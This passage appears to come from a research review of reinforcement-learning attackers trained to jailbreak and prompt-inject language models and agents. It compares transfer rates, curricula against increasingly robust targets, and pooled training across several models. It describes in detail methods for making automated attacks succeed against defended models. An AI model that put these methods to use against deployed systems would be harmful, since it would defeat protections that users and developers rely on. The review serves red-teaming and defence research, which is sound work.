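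These models resisted 97.5% to 99.4% of stored attacks from six methods. After training on attacks from an ordinary GFlowNet, the same models resisted 56% to 99.7%, and eight of the nine resisted no more than about 91%.

There are no results for the nine models without any extra training. The nearest substitute is training on prompts from an untrained attacker, which left a good deal of room for attacks:

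| Model family | Share of stored attacks that worked, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B) | 28%, 24%, 20% |
| Llama 3 (3B, 8B, 70B) | 49%, 36%, 28% |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 12B, 27B) | 15%, 12%, 11% |

Stored attacks built for a small Qwen model worked on all nine models, but less often on the larger models in each family. The other Qwen models were less vulnerable than the Llama models, which is further evidence against the idea that attacks transfer best within a family. These rates combine six attack methods, two of which used no reinforcement learning and rarely worked even on the source model, so the rates for trained attackers alone must be higher.

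The near-perfect defence is less impressive than it looks, because every test attack came from an attacker built around Qwen2.5-1.5B. Yun and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the protected larger models, a test that retrained Go programs failed. The protected models may also refuse too many harmless questions. One sample attack, which the classifier flagged as specialised advice, asks how tetanus is treated. The researchers found no loss on six general benchmarks for the small model, but those benchmarks mostly don't measure this kind of refusal.

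### Why a fixed text works on more than one model

Research on replay began with optimised suffixes, which need no trained attacker. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) used a model's weights to search for a suffix that would make the model answer any harmful request, and reported that the suffixes also worked on other models. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested this on 13 open models. It measured how much adding each suffix to the same requests raised the attack success rate (ASR), and counted any decrease as zero.

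Strings optimised on the Vicuna and Guanaco models did not, on average, raise the attack success rate on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B or one of the Starling models. Strings did not transfer reliably between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B in either direction, partly because those optimised on the 13B model raised the attack success rate on that model itself by only 4 points on average. Models trained on preferences between answers resisted the strings much better than models that had only imitated examples of safe answers.

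These findings probably understate how well learned attacks transfer, because the search adjusts each token to suit the source model's weights and nothing in it favours text that other models would interpret the same way. Most trained attackers write ordinary language, like the one that hid its requests in crime novels and transferred well. The suffixes of Chen and colleagues are an intermediate case, since a trained model wrote them but some are close to nonsense. With learned attacks, too, researchers need to check that an attack works on its source model before they count its failure on another model as a failure of transfer. Meade and colleagues also optimised three strings for each source model and found that they varied a great deal, much as training runs do.

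*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with transfer. One of them is a property of the request without the suffix. If that correlation also holds for learned suffixes, it could help explain why the results on Gemini 2.5 Flash varied so much between tasks.

Angell and colleagues found a link between how similar models are internally and how well jailbreaks transfer between them. This link should also hold for a trained attacker's stored attacks, because the jailbreaks in their study were also fixed texts. A tester could check this on open models with attacks from any of these studies. The link may not hold for an attacker that reads replies, because it can switch to a different type of attack when the target is unlike the model it was trained against.

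### What replay can establish about a policy

If a stored attack works on a new model, an outsider could exploit that model without practising on it, and the attacker has written at least one attack that isn't specific to the model it was trained against. Failure is much harder to interpret. The new model may be robust, the attacker may have suffered mode collapse and produced only a few kinds of attack, or the stored attacks may have been tailored so closely to the original model that they were never likely to work on another.

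A tester could separate these by measuring four success rates on the same tasks: stored attacks sent back to the source, stored attacks sent to the new model, new attacks written without access to the new model, and new attacks written after trial runs on it. If only the last rate is high, the attacker's general skill is searching for weaknesses, and its stored attacks will not reveal that skill. None of these studies reports all four rates for one attacker.

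## Training against a sequence of harder models

Replay and training both need attacks that have worked at least once. Against a robust model, a small attacker may never produce one, which Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) call the cold-start problem. In *Climbing the Hill*, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write prompt injections against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. After training directly against either one, the attacker had a success rate of 0%. Their solution is a curriculum that trains a single attacker against a series of increasingly robust models. The finished attacker also succeeded against models outside the series.

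### Why training can fail to start

Under GRPO, the attacker learns nothing from a group of attacks that all earn the same reward. Yin and colleagues call a group informative if it holds at least one success and at least one failure. If each attack on a task succeeds independently with probability s, the chance that a group of K attacks is informative is

Λ = 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

The subtracted terms are the chance that all K attacks fail and the chance that all K succeed. For groups of eight, Λ is about 0.8% when s is 0.001 and 57% when s is 0.1. At the lower rate, the trainer would send about 1,000 attacks for every informative group. Larger groups don't reduce this number. With 15 attacks per group, Λ rises to 1.5%, but each group takes nearly twice as many queries, so the trainer would still send about 1,000 attacks per informative group.

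For groups of two, the formula reduces to 2s(1 − s), which is highest when half the attacks succeed. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) uses s(1 − s) to choose training questions for reasoning models. The trainer tries each question several times, multiplies the success rate by the failure rate, and keeps the questions with the highest products. A red teamer could choose tasks this way, but only if the attacker sometimes succeeds on some of them. The untrained attacker had no such tasks against Luna and Terra.

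### PISmith

At each stage, the researchers trained the attacker with PISmith, an algorithm that three of them had helped develop for targets where attacks rarely succeed. PISmith changes GRPO in two main ways. First, it adds a bonus for keeping the attacker's choice of words unpredictable, so that the attacker doesn't settle on the wording of its few early successes. The bonus becomes up to ten times stronger as the average reward falls below 0.5, and it switches off when the wording is varied enough, because more randomness would produce incoherent text. Second, PISmith multiplies the score of a successful attack by up to five when successes are rare. In a group of eight attacks with one success, the successful attack's score would rise from about 2.6 to about 10.6, while the failures would keep their usual scores.

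PISmith also drops the usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the attacker. The reference copy is an ordinary language model with no particular skill at attacking, so the penalty would limit how much the attacker could improve.

The PISmith paper by Yin and colleagues measured what each change contributes. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, standard GRPO had an average single-attempt success rate of 5% across 13 sets of tasks, compared with 87% for the full method. Without the unpredictability bonus the rate was 9%, and without the extra weight on successes it was 57%.

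These changes help when successes are rare, but not when there are none. Multiplying by five then has no effect, and the bonus may make the attacks more varied but still leaves the attacker with no success to learn from. In mathematics, a trainer can begin with easier problems. The PISmith paper argued that this is hard to do for prompt injection, because the difficulty depends on the target and its defences. *Climbing the Hill* avoids this problem by keeping the tasks the same and changing the target.

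### Choosing the next target

After each stage, the researchers freeze the attacker and test it on the training tasks against candidate models for the next stage. If it ever beats the final target, they train it against that target next. Otherwise they train it against the most robust model that it sometimes beats. If it beats none of them, the procedure fails. Each stage starts with the attacker weights from the previous stage and uses the same tasks, instructions and algorithm.

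The rule requires Λ to be above some minimum at the start of every stage, but in practice the researchers accept any success rate above zero. The test for the Terra stage took 1,800 attacks, ten on each of 180 tasks, whereas a default PISmith training run uses 15,000. The test also comes close to measuring Λ directly, because ASR@10 is the share of groups of ten attacks that contain at least one success.

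This rule favours harder targets than the learnability criterion, s(1 − s), which would pick a model that the attacker beats about half the time. Yin and colleagues move to the hardest model the attacker can beat at all. Nobody has compared the two approaches for red teaming.

The tasks come from AgentDyn, a collection of 560 test cases in which a simulated agent handles shopping, daily life or GitHub tasks. The researchers trained the attacker on the 180 GitHub cases and tested it on all 560. The table shows ASR@1, then ASR@10, for each sequence of training targets.

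| Training targets, in order | Tested on Luna | Tested on Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model used in the test | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 0.4% / 1.4% | no figure |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 66.3% / 87.5% | no figure |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | no figure | 0.9% / 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 69.6% / 93.8% | 18.3% / 45.0% |

RL-Hammer, which trained on an easy model and the hard one together, also scored zero against both.

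GPT-5-nano was a workable first target because PISmith can train against it directly. In the earlier paper, an attacker trained against GPT-5-nano on AgentDyn's GitHub tasks and a set of office tasks had an ASR@10 of 88% on AgentDyn.

### What the early stages teach

Each stage starts with a small test of transfer, because the attacker faces a model it hasn't trained on. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra. After a further stage on Luna, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts against Terra (about 34), spread over 11 of the 180 tasks (an ASR@10 of 6.1%). Training on Terra then raised its ASR@10 on the same tasks to 58.3%, so most of the tasks it eventually succeeded on were ones where it had failed every attempt in the test.

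The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra, but its true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.17% if the attempts were independent. A training run sends many more attacks than the test does, so a few may succeed. This could explain how the sequence that skipped Luna still reached an ASR@10 of 1.6%.

The researchers report no such test for the Luna stage. They write that Luna blocked nearly all the attacks from the attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini, which fits its final ASR@10 of 1.4%. But we can't compare its starting rate with that of the attacker trained on GPT-5-nano.

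GPT-4o-mini may have been a poor first target because it was too easy, or because training against it rewarded the wrong kind of attack. One example in the paper supports the second explanation. For the same test case, the attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini wrote commands that cancelled the user's task, while all the later attackers kept the user's task and presented the injected one as part of it. This single example doesn't show how often each attacker used each approach. The researchers argue that robust models learn to reject text that openly contradicts the user. GPT-5-nano also refused nearly all of Slingshot's commands.

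The models also differ in age and family. GPT-5-nano, Luna and Terra all belong to OpenAI's GPT-5 series and may have had similar safety training, whereas GPT-4o-mini is older. To separate the effect of similarity from that of robustness, the researchers could start the attacker's training on another developer's model that is about as robust as GPT-5-nano. They could also train the attacker on GPT-4o-mini, then GPT-5-nano, then Luna. If that worked, training on GPT-4o-mini would be insufficient preparation for Luna but not harmful.

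### Harder tasks and harder targets

Mathematical analysis supports using curricula when rewards are rare. *h1* (2025) analyses a simplified model of long reasoning problems in which a learner earns a reward only if it gets every step right. With a 50% chance of success at each step, it would complete a ten-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the number of attempts needed for training grows exponentially with problem length when the learner trains directly on long problems, but only polynomially when it starts with short problems and moves to longer ones.

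That proof relies on each problem containing the one before it, so that everything learned on a nine-step problem, for example, is useful on a ten-step one. With a sequence of target models, beating an easy model may not be part of beating a harder one, and the GPT-4o-mini result suggests that sometimes it isn't.

*Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) studies an even simpler case, in which an agent learns to intercept a target. A curriculum helps only marginally when rewards are frequent, but the agent may not learn at all without one when rewards are rare. A good curriculum also helps the agent avoid poor strategies that it can't improve by small changes. Issuing commands that cancel the user's task may be such a strategy, in which case training against GPT-4o-mini would have led the attacker towards it.

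One way to keep the stages similar is to make the easier targets from the hard one. In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) weakened the safety training of three copies of a model by fine-tuning them to different degrees on 100 harmful questions and answers. They then trained a jailbreak attacker on the weakest copy first and the most robust last. The attacker's reward rose steadily, which it did not do when they trained on the original model. An attack that works on a weakened copy should have a fair chance of working on the original, since the two differ only in a little extra training. But this method requires fine-tuning the target, so it is easier for a developer to use on its own models than for an outside tester to use.

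A trainer can also make the target harder during training, as Yun and colleagues did by retraining their target model between rounds. They could reset the attacker each time because an untrained attacker could still find an attack that worked against their small model. Resetting the attacker when training against Terra would bring back the cold start, so Yin and colleagues had to carry the attacker's weights forward.

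A stronger attacker might not need a curriculum. The success rate s depends on the attacker as well as the target, and Yin and colleagues used an attacker with only 4 billion parameters. Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. A model like that might find a few successful attacks on Terra without preparation, and PISmith could then build on them. *Climbing the Hill* doesn't test a larger attacker, so its zero success rates show only that this small model couldn't get started.

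### Seven unseen targets

After training the attacker against GPT-5-nano, Luna and then Terra, Yin and colleagues tested it on six models not used in its training. They also report a smaller test on GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the GPT-5.6 family, which they couldn't afford to train against. The attacker wrote ten new attacks for each test case without seeing the target's replies, so this is policy transfer without queries.

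The last two columns of the table show ASR@10 for the GitHub tasks, which the attacker had trained on, and for the other 380 tasks, which it hadn't. The figures for the other tasks are calculated from the paper's separate results for daily life and shopping.

| Target | Untrained, ASR@10 | Trained, ASR@1 | Trained, ASR@10 | GitHub tasks, ASR@10 | Other tasks, ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra (source) | no figure | 18.3% | 45.0% | 58.3% | 38.7% |
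| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.0% | 71.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 0.0% | 49.0% | 87.1% | 80.0% | 90.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.0% | 21.4% | 47.3% | 80.0% | 31.8% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 0.2% | 14.2% | 35.5% | 46.7% | 30.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0.0% | 7.7% | 22.3% | 43.9% | 12.1% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 0.0% | 6.6% | 21.8% | 25.6% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | no figure | 2.9% | 7.3% | 16.7% | 2.9% |

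This is much clearer evidence of transfer than Slingshot's results, because Slingshot's untrained version already succeeded fairly often against several targets. Here, the untrained attacker almost never succeeded against the six main targets, so nearly all of the trained attacker's success against them came from training. A standard injection that comes with AgentDyn did no better than the untrained attacker, except against the Qwen model, where it worked 3.6% of the time.

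The tasks affect some results as much as the model does. Against GPT-6-Luna, the attacker succeeded on 80.0% of the GitHub tasks, more than against Terra, its source model, but it succeeded only 31.8% of the time on the other tasks, less than against Terra. GLM-5.3-flash shows a similar gap between the two sets of tasks. The last column is the better guide for a tester whose tasks and model are both new.

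The Qwen result also counts against SecOPD, which is extra training meant to protect a model against attackers that adapt to it. This attacker had not been trained against the defended model, but it still had an ASR@10 of 87.1%. There is no result for the same Qwen model without SecOPD, so the defence may still have reduced the success rate.

A model's family doesn't predict these results well. Sol belongs to the same family as Terra and was the hardest of the seven to attack, while the two easiest came from other developers. Differences in robustness explain this pattern more easily than shared safety training does. But robustness doesn't explain everything, because the attacker did much better against GPT-6-Luna than against Gemini on the GitHub tasks and only moderately better on the other tasks.

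We can't tell how much of the transfer came from training on Terra, because Yin and colleagues didn't run the attackers from the earlier stages, or from any other curriculum, on the six models. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano might have done almost as well against DeepSeek, for example, in which case a tester could skip two expensive stages. With results from only one attacker, we also can't tell whether it succeeded against a model because that model is easy to attack or because it is similar to the models used in training.

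The paper reports no repeated training runs either. Shilov and colleagues found that two attackers trained on the same target can differ widely, and chance may matter even more when training starts with few successes. Terra's training began with successes on 11 tasks. Another run might begin with two or thirty, and learn a different kind of attack from those successes. The gap between 1.6% and 45.0% is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but the half-point difference between GLM and Gemini is too small to rank them.

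The attack worked on Terra at all three reasoning settings, and more reasoning protected the model only slightly. The researchers varied how much Terra reasoned before acting, without retraining the attacker. ASR@10 fell from 48.4% at low effort to 45.0% at medium and 43.6% at high.

### A few strategies that work widely

The transfer may not reflect a wide range of attacks. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested PISmith on two small open models and found that it kept reusing a few strategies. They had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, then built a list of recurring strategies from the descriptions. As training went on, they scored how well the growing list explained attacks from a separate method. The score levelled off or fell after about the first 50 of 250 training steps, though it should have risen if PISmith had kept finding strategies that the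 other method also used.

PISmith gives the attacker a bonus for unpredictable wording, which it can earn by rephrasing the same idea, and this limits how useful the attacks are for defence. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the training tasks, about twice RL-Hammer's share. Using reinforcement learning, He and colleagues then trained a defended model on each method's attacks. The strongest of three new attacks beat the model trained on PISmith's attacks 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's.

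He and colleagues didn't study the attacker trained on Terra, and the long curriculum may have taught it more strategies. But it could also have achieved the results in the table with a narrow strategy, like the attacker that presented nearly every request as part of a crime novel. If most current agents accept a certain kind of false claim about the user's task, an attacker can beat many of them with that kind of claim alone. It would then miss weaknesses that require a different approach, and it might stop transferring once developers trained their models against such claims.

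### Moving to new tasks

The researchers also tested their attackers on AgentDojo, the older collection of simulated agent tasks. Each attacker's target was the last model it had trained against, so only the tasks were new. The attacker trained against GPT-5-nano and Luna had an ASR@10 of 72.5% against Luna, and the one trained against those two and Terra had 29.9% against Terra. The untrained attacker scored zero against both targets.

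These rates are about 15 points lower than on AgentDyn. They also vary widely between settings. Against Terra, the attacker succeeded on 91.4% of the Slack tasks but 17.7% of the office tasks. AgentDyn is based on AgentDojo, so success on tasks from an unrelated collection could be even lower.

### Continuing on a new model

A transferred attacker that succeeds only occasionally can still be a good starting point for more training. Yin and colleagues took the attacker trained on Terra and continued its training on Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, again using only the GitHub tasks. An untrained attacker never succeeded against Muse-Spark on those tasks, so it would have had no successes to learn from at the start. Further training raised the transferred attacker's ASR@10 from 35.5% to 82.3% and its ASR@1 from 14.2% to 61.9%.

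These figures imply a retention of about 43% at ten attempts and 23% at one. On tasks outside the training set, retention is about 41% and 19%. The attacker trained on Muse-Spark is the transferred attacker after an extra stage of training, so part of its advantage may come from longer training in general. Even so, the transferred attacker's success rate was less than half of what it reached with further training.

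The researchers then tried both attackers on Muse-Spark-1.3, a newer version that neither had trained against and that Meta says resists prompt injection better. The attacker trained only on Terra had an ASR@10 of 22.0%, and the one trained further on version 1.2 had 73.9%. The extra training added about 52 points against version 1.3, compared with about 47 against version 1.2. An attacker trained on one version may therefore remain useful for the next, which would help developers that release frequent updates.

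It isn't clear whether the extra stage taught the attacker about Muse-Spark in particular or made it better at attacking in general. The researchers could find out by retesting the attacker on the other five models. If its success rates rose there too, general skill would explain much of the gain, but if they fell, the attacker would have specialised. When Guo and colleagues gave their jailbreak attacker limited extra training on Llama 2 7B, its success rate rose by 3.8% on that model and also improved on Qwen2.5-7B and Vicuna-7B, but fell by 4.3% on Llama 3 8B. Changes that small could be chance, and their attacker had much less room to improve than the one that moved to Muse-Spark.

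We can't calculate retention for the other five models because there is no attacker trained on each of them to compare with. Gemini's 21.8% could mean that Gemini is fairly robust or that this attacker is poorly suited to it. Muse-Spark's 35.5% also looked moderate, but further training more than doubled it. Further training might do the same for Sol. The transferred attacker's ASR@10 on Sol's GitHub tasks was 16.7%, well above the 6.1% at which training on Terra began, so by the researchers' test an attacker could start learning from Sol immediately.

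## Training against several fixed models at once

A curriculum trains an attacker against one target after another. Pooled training keeps several frozen targets in use throughout and mixes their rewards. With two targets, M₁ and M₂, the attacker maximises

J(φ) = E[ w₁ r(g, M₁(p)) + w₂ r(g, M₂(p)) ]

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. An attack that exploits a quirk of M₁ now earns at most w₁, while one that works on both models earns 1. This is why the attacker trained on both targets in the three-attack example settled on type b, which was the best choice against neither.

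The formula rewards a high average success rate, even if the attack works poorly on some targets. With equal weights, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time on one target and 40% on the other gets a higher reward than one that succeeds 60% of the time on both. With three or more targets, an attacker can neglect one and still score well. A trainer could instead reward only attacks that succeed on every target, but these are rarer, so the attacker would have less to learn from.

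Pooling need not cost anything to an attacker that sees replies, because it can treat each target differently.

### RL-Hammer

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) uses pooling to get past the cold start. Its method, RL-Hammer, trains Llama 3.1 8B to write prompt injections and sends every attack to two targets, a robust model and an undefended copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The reward is α if the attack works only on the robust target, 1 − α if it works only on the undefended one, and 1 if it works on both, which is the weighted average above.

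Training against a robust model alone gave the attacker almost no reward. Starting with an easy model and then switching to GPT-4o didn't help, because the attacker still earned almost no reward after the switch. Partway through training on the easy model, a few attacks did work on Meta-SecAlign-8B, the Llama model hardened against prompt injection. But the attacker got no extra reward for this, so training didn't favor keeping those attacks.

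Pooling the rewards from both models lets GRPO distinguish between attacks that all beat the easy model. Suppose all eight attacks in a group beat the easy model and one also beats the robust model. If the attacker trains against the easy model alone, GRPO gives every attack a score of zero. With the pooled reward, the attack that beats both models scores about +2.6 and the others about −0.4. These scores don't depend on α, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. Wen and colleagues also tested a stricter reward, but the attacker learned much more slowly and ended up far weaker.

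The researchers trained the attacker on 310 goals from InjecAgent, a collection of simulated agent tasks, and tested it on 100 others. Each agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use, so the tests favour the attacker. The attacker makes eight attempts per goal in each of 40 passes, which comes to about 99,000 attacks per training run, each sent to both targets.

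The transfer averages in the table are calculated from the paper's figures and leave out every model the pooled attacker trained on. The fourth column shows how an attacker trained only on the easy Llama did on the same unseen models.

| Robust target in the pool | ASR on that target | Average on unseen models | Easy-only attacker, same models | Lowest and highest on unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
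| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 98% | 25.4% | 2.1% | 0% to 99% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 35.0% | 7.5% | 0% to 94% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 16.6% | 7.5% | 0% to 59% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 72% on GPT-5, 29% on GPT-5-mini | 41.0% | 8.6% | 6% to 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 27.5% | 7.5% | 0% to 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 0% to 46% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 77% | 27.6% | 5.9% | 0% to 89% |

All seven pooled attackers transferred better on average than the attacker trained on the easy model alone. The untrained attacker did not exceed 3% on any of these models, so nearly all of the trained attackers' success on them is transfer gain.

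The averages combine very uneven results. GPT-4o-mini was vulnerable to every pooled attacker, while attackers that hadn't trained on GPT-5 succeeded against it at most 1% of the time. One pooled attacker succeeded against GPT-5 72% of the time, and a tester with only the other six would have missed that weakness. The attacker trained on GPT-4o succeeded 38% of the time against Claude 4 Sonnet and never against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

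Mode collapse probably explains some of this. Wen and colleagues found that each attacker tends to settle on one pattern, which depends on the random seed. One run produced polite requests and another commands. Some attackers put the same sentences before and after every goal. When the researchers added rewards for variety, the attackers changed the capitalisation or added irrelevant questions but kept the same underlying attack.

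The GPT-5 row also shows that pooling can leave an attacker weak against one of the models it trained on. That attacker seems to have trained on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Llama, yet it beat GPT-5-mini only 29% of the time, compared with 92% for the attacker that trained on just GPT-5-mini and Llama. Rewarding average success across models allows such uneven results, though another training run might have divided the attacker's success differently.

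The attacker that had a 99% success rate on Meta-SecAlign-70B was trained against the 8B version, and Wen and colleagues attribute the result to weaknesses shared within the family. It may also have helped that the two models received the same kind of defensive training and that the researchers gave both their tools through a text prompt, whereas the commercial models used their own tool-calling systems.

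### Zero successes a year later

In September 2026, Yin and colleagues reported that RL-Hammer, trained with the same recipe and again with Llama 3.1 8B as the easy target, had a zero success rate against both GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. Training against an easy and a robust model together works only if some attacks that succeed on the easy model also occasionally succeed on the robust one, and apparently none did in this case.

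One likely reason is that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections written by GPT-Red, as Wallace and colleagues report. A model trained against a strong learned attacker should have fewer of the weaknesses that a small attacker finds first.

Pooling did better in another experiment, where Shilov and colleagues used RL-Hammer against Luna, with GPT-OSS-20B as the easy target, and reached a 36% success rate. Their tests came from InjecAgent and counted an attack as successful if the agent's first tool call named the attacker's tool, which is easier than getting an agent to complete a task in AgentDyn. The choice of easy target may matter too. Training against Luna and Llama on the InjecAgent tasks would show whether the tasks or the easy target made the difference.

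### TRACE

*Not All Turns Matter* (May 2026) applies pooling to jailbreaks spread over a conversation. Its method, TRACE, trains Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters, to hold conversations of up to five messages, reading each reply before writing the next message. A default run has 4,160 conversations and takes about four hours on four graphics processors.

Ordinary GRPO gives every message in a successful conversation the same credit. To find out which messages mattered, the researchers removed one earlier exchange at a time, sent the final message again and checked whether the target still gave a harmful answer. In successful conversations, about 47% of the earlier exchanges were necessary and the rest were redundant. In failed conversations, removing an exchange produced a success only 5.9% of the time.

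TRACE uses this test during training. For a successful conversation, it removes each earlier exchange in turn, measures how far the harm score drops, and shifts credit towards the messages whose removal caused the largest drops. The average credit stays the same, and with the default settings every message keeps at least 60% of its ordinary credit. The test is only approximate, because the gap in the conversation may itself confuse the target.

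TRACE uses a different rule for failed conversations, because there is no success to attribute to particular messages. It assigns more of the blame to messages that are unusually harmful or harmless compared with messages at the same position in successful conversations against the same target. It also blames messages that stray too far from the original request. An optional penalty applies to messages that trigger a refusal.

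Across three targets and three collections of harmful requests, the untrained attacker had an average success rate of 29.0%, and the one trained with ordinary GRPO had 72.4%. Credit for successes raised the GRPO figure to 77.5%, blame for failures to 81.6%, and the refusal penalty to 85.0%.

### How the targets differ

The profiles that TRACE uses for failed conversations also show that the pacing that succeeds differs between targets. They come from a preliminary GRPO run against each target. The table shows what share of the attacker's messages a safety classifier labelled unsafe at each point in successful conversations.

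| Target | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 | Message 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 34% | 56% | 61% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2% | 7% | 18% | 26% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 38% | 41% | 55% | 47% |

Almost all successful attacks on GPT-OSS began with harmless messages and became explicit late. On Llama, nearly a third were openly harmful from the start. An attacker could often recover from an early refusal on Qwen but rarely on GPT-OSS. Each model faced a different attacker, though, so these differences partly reflect habits that each attacker happened to learn. Sending the same conversation plans to all three models would separate the effect of the attacker from that of the model.

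### TRACE on other models

The next table gives the average ASR over the three collections, with one conversation per request. The first row is the untrained attacker.

| Attacker trained on | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0% | 20.8% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.9% | 42.9% | 41.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.5% | 80.1% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 51.2% | 78.4% |
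| GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B | 89.6% | 84.3% | 87.4% |

The attacker trained on Qwen, the most weakly defended target, transferred worst. On Llama, it did 16 points worse than the attacker trained on GPT-OSS, and on GPT-OSS it did 8 points worse than the attacker trained on Llama. The attackers trained on the two better-defended models lost about 4 points when they moved to Qwen, much less than one would expect from IHO's loss in both directions.

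But robustness doesn't fully explain the results. The GPT-OSS attacker did well on Qwen but much less well on Llama, and the Llama attacker had similar trouble with GPT-OSS. Their home advantage as a pair is 25 points. Judging by the profiles, the Llama attacker may become explicit too early for GPT-OSS. The profiles explain the GPT-OSS attacker's trouble with Llama less well. Successful messages stayed closer in meaning to the original request on Llama than on GPT-OSS, so the GPT-OSS attacker may be too indirect for Llama. But later messages on Qwen were just as close, and the GPT-OSS attacker did well there.

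The pooled attacker beat each single-target attacker on the model that attacker was trained on, so pooling apparently required no compromise. It can read the target's replies and may have learned to pace each conversation accordingly. However, the pooled attacker's lead depends on the judge, and the table uses the classifier that also supplied the training reward. When GPT-4o judged the answers, the pooled attacker scored 69.4% on Llama, compared with 73.3% for the attacker trained on Llama alone, and on GPT-OSS it trailed the single-target attacker by 1 point. Some of its apparent advantage may come from learning what the classifier accepts.

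The pooled attacker's 89.6% on Qwen adds little evidence of transfer to an unseen model, because both single-target attackers already reached about 87% on Qwen. The untrained attacker reached 43%. The paper compares the pooled attacker's result with averages of about 70% for the single-target attackers on models they hadn't trained on, but those averages include a harder target as well as Qwen.

Closed models are a better test. On HarmBench requests, the pooled attacker succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini and 74.8% on GPT-4o, 3 to 4 points more than an attacker trained on GPT-OSS alone. It succeeded 79.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 77.8% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker trained on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from the same company as Gemini, reached 68.8% and 70.2%. Training on two unrelated models therefore worked better against Gemini than training on one related model, by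 about 11 points on Flash and 8 on Pro.

A similar test within the Qwen family gives some evidence that related models share weaknesses. The attacker trained on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 64% to 71% of the time on the three larger Qwen2.5 models, well above its rates on GPT-OSS and Llama. Slingshot showed the opposite pattern, but its attacks were single messages meant to trigger a forbidden action rather than a harmful answer.

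### The refusal penalty

The researchers trained the pooled attacker without the refusal penalty because the penalty had hurt transfer. Removing it had a larger effect than any gain from pooling. The Qwen-trained attacker's score rose from 41.4% to 66.2% on GPT-OSS. The Gemma-trained attacker's score rose from 48.0% to 68.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 31.2% to 70.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both attackers did slightly worse on their source models without the penalty.

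The penalty teaches an attacker one model's boundary, and other models have different boundaries. It also undermines two of the comparisons above. The Qwen attacker in the table was trained with the penalty. Without the penalty, it reached 66.2%, which is higher than the Llama attacker's 51.2% on GPT-OSS. The conclusion that weak sources transfer worse may therefore depend on whether the penalty was used. The pooled attacker's advantage over the single-target attackers in the table is similarly hard to attribute to pooling. The Gemini comparison avoids this problem because the Gemma attacker, like the pooled one, was trained without the penalty.

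### What Jailbreak-R1 trained on

Guo and colleagues trained Jailbreak-R1 against three weakened copies of one model and tested it on eight models. Each copy was the target for a third of the training requests, so the attacker never faced several models at once. Making the copies required fine-tuning, so the four closed models in the tests must have been new to the attacker.

On those four models, the attacker succeeded on 76.5% of HarmBench requests with GPT-3.5, 62.0% with GPT-4o, 47.0% with Gemini 2.0 and 36.0% with Claude 3.5. These figures don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because there is no untrained baseline. Before reinforcement learning, the attacker had learned to imitate 2,000 attacks based on real jailbreaks. A version that skipped this step averaged 55.9% across all eight models, compared with 65.2% for the full method, so the examples helped but were not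 essential.

Later comparisons tend to make Jailbreak-R1 look weak because they use it without training it against the target model. Wen and colleagues report that it succeeded against GPT-4o 9.6% of the time with one attempt and 47.1% with ten, while RL-Hammer, whose training includes the model under attack, reached 99.0%. *Not All Turns Matter* likewise ran the released Jailbreak-R1 attacker without further training. These results reflect the advantage of access to the target at least as much as the quality of either method.

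Jailbreak-R1 is evidence about one model at several levels of robustness, much like Slingshot's two versions of one target, and says little about variety.

### Variety, robustness or more training

Using a pool of target models instead of a single one changes three things at once: the attacker trains against more models, at least one of them is usually robust, and the attacker may learn for longer before its rewards stop varying.

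More training alone is the least convincing explanation for RL-Hammer's results. The pooled attackers and the one trained only on Llama followed the same recipe of 40 passes over the same goals. The attacks that worked on Meta-SecAlign appeared in the middle of the run, so further training on the easy model seems to have made transfer worse. However, the pooled attackers probably got more useful training from the same number of attacks. GRPO learns from differences in reward, so an attacker that always succeeds learns nothing, and the Llama attacker ended at 100% success. A robust second target kept the rewards varying.

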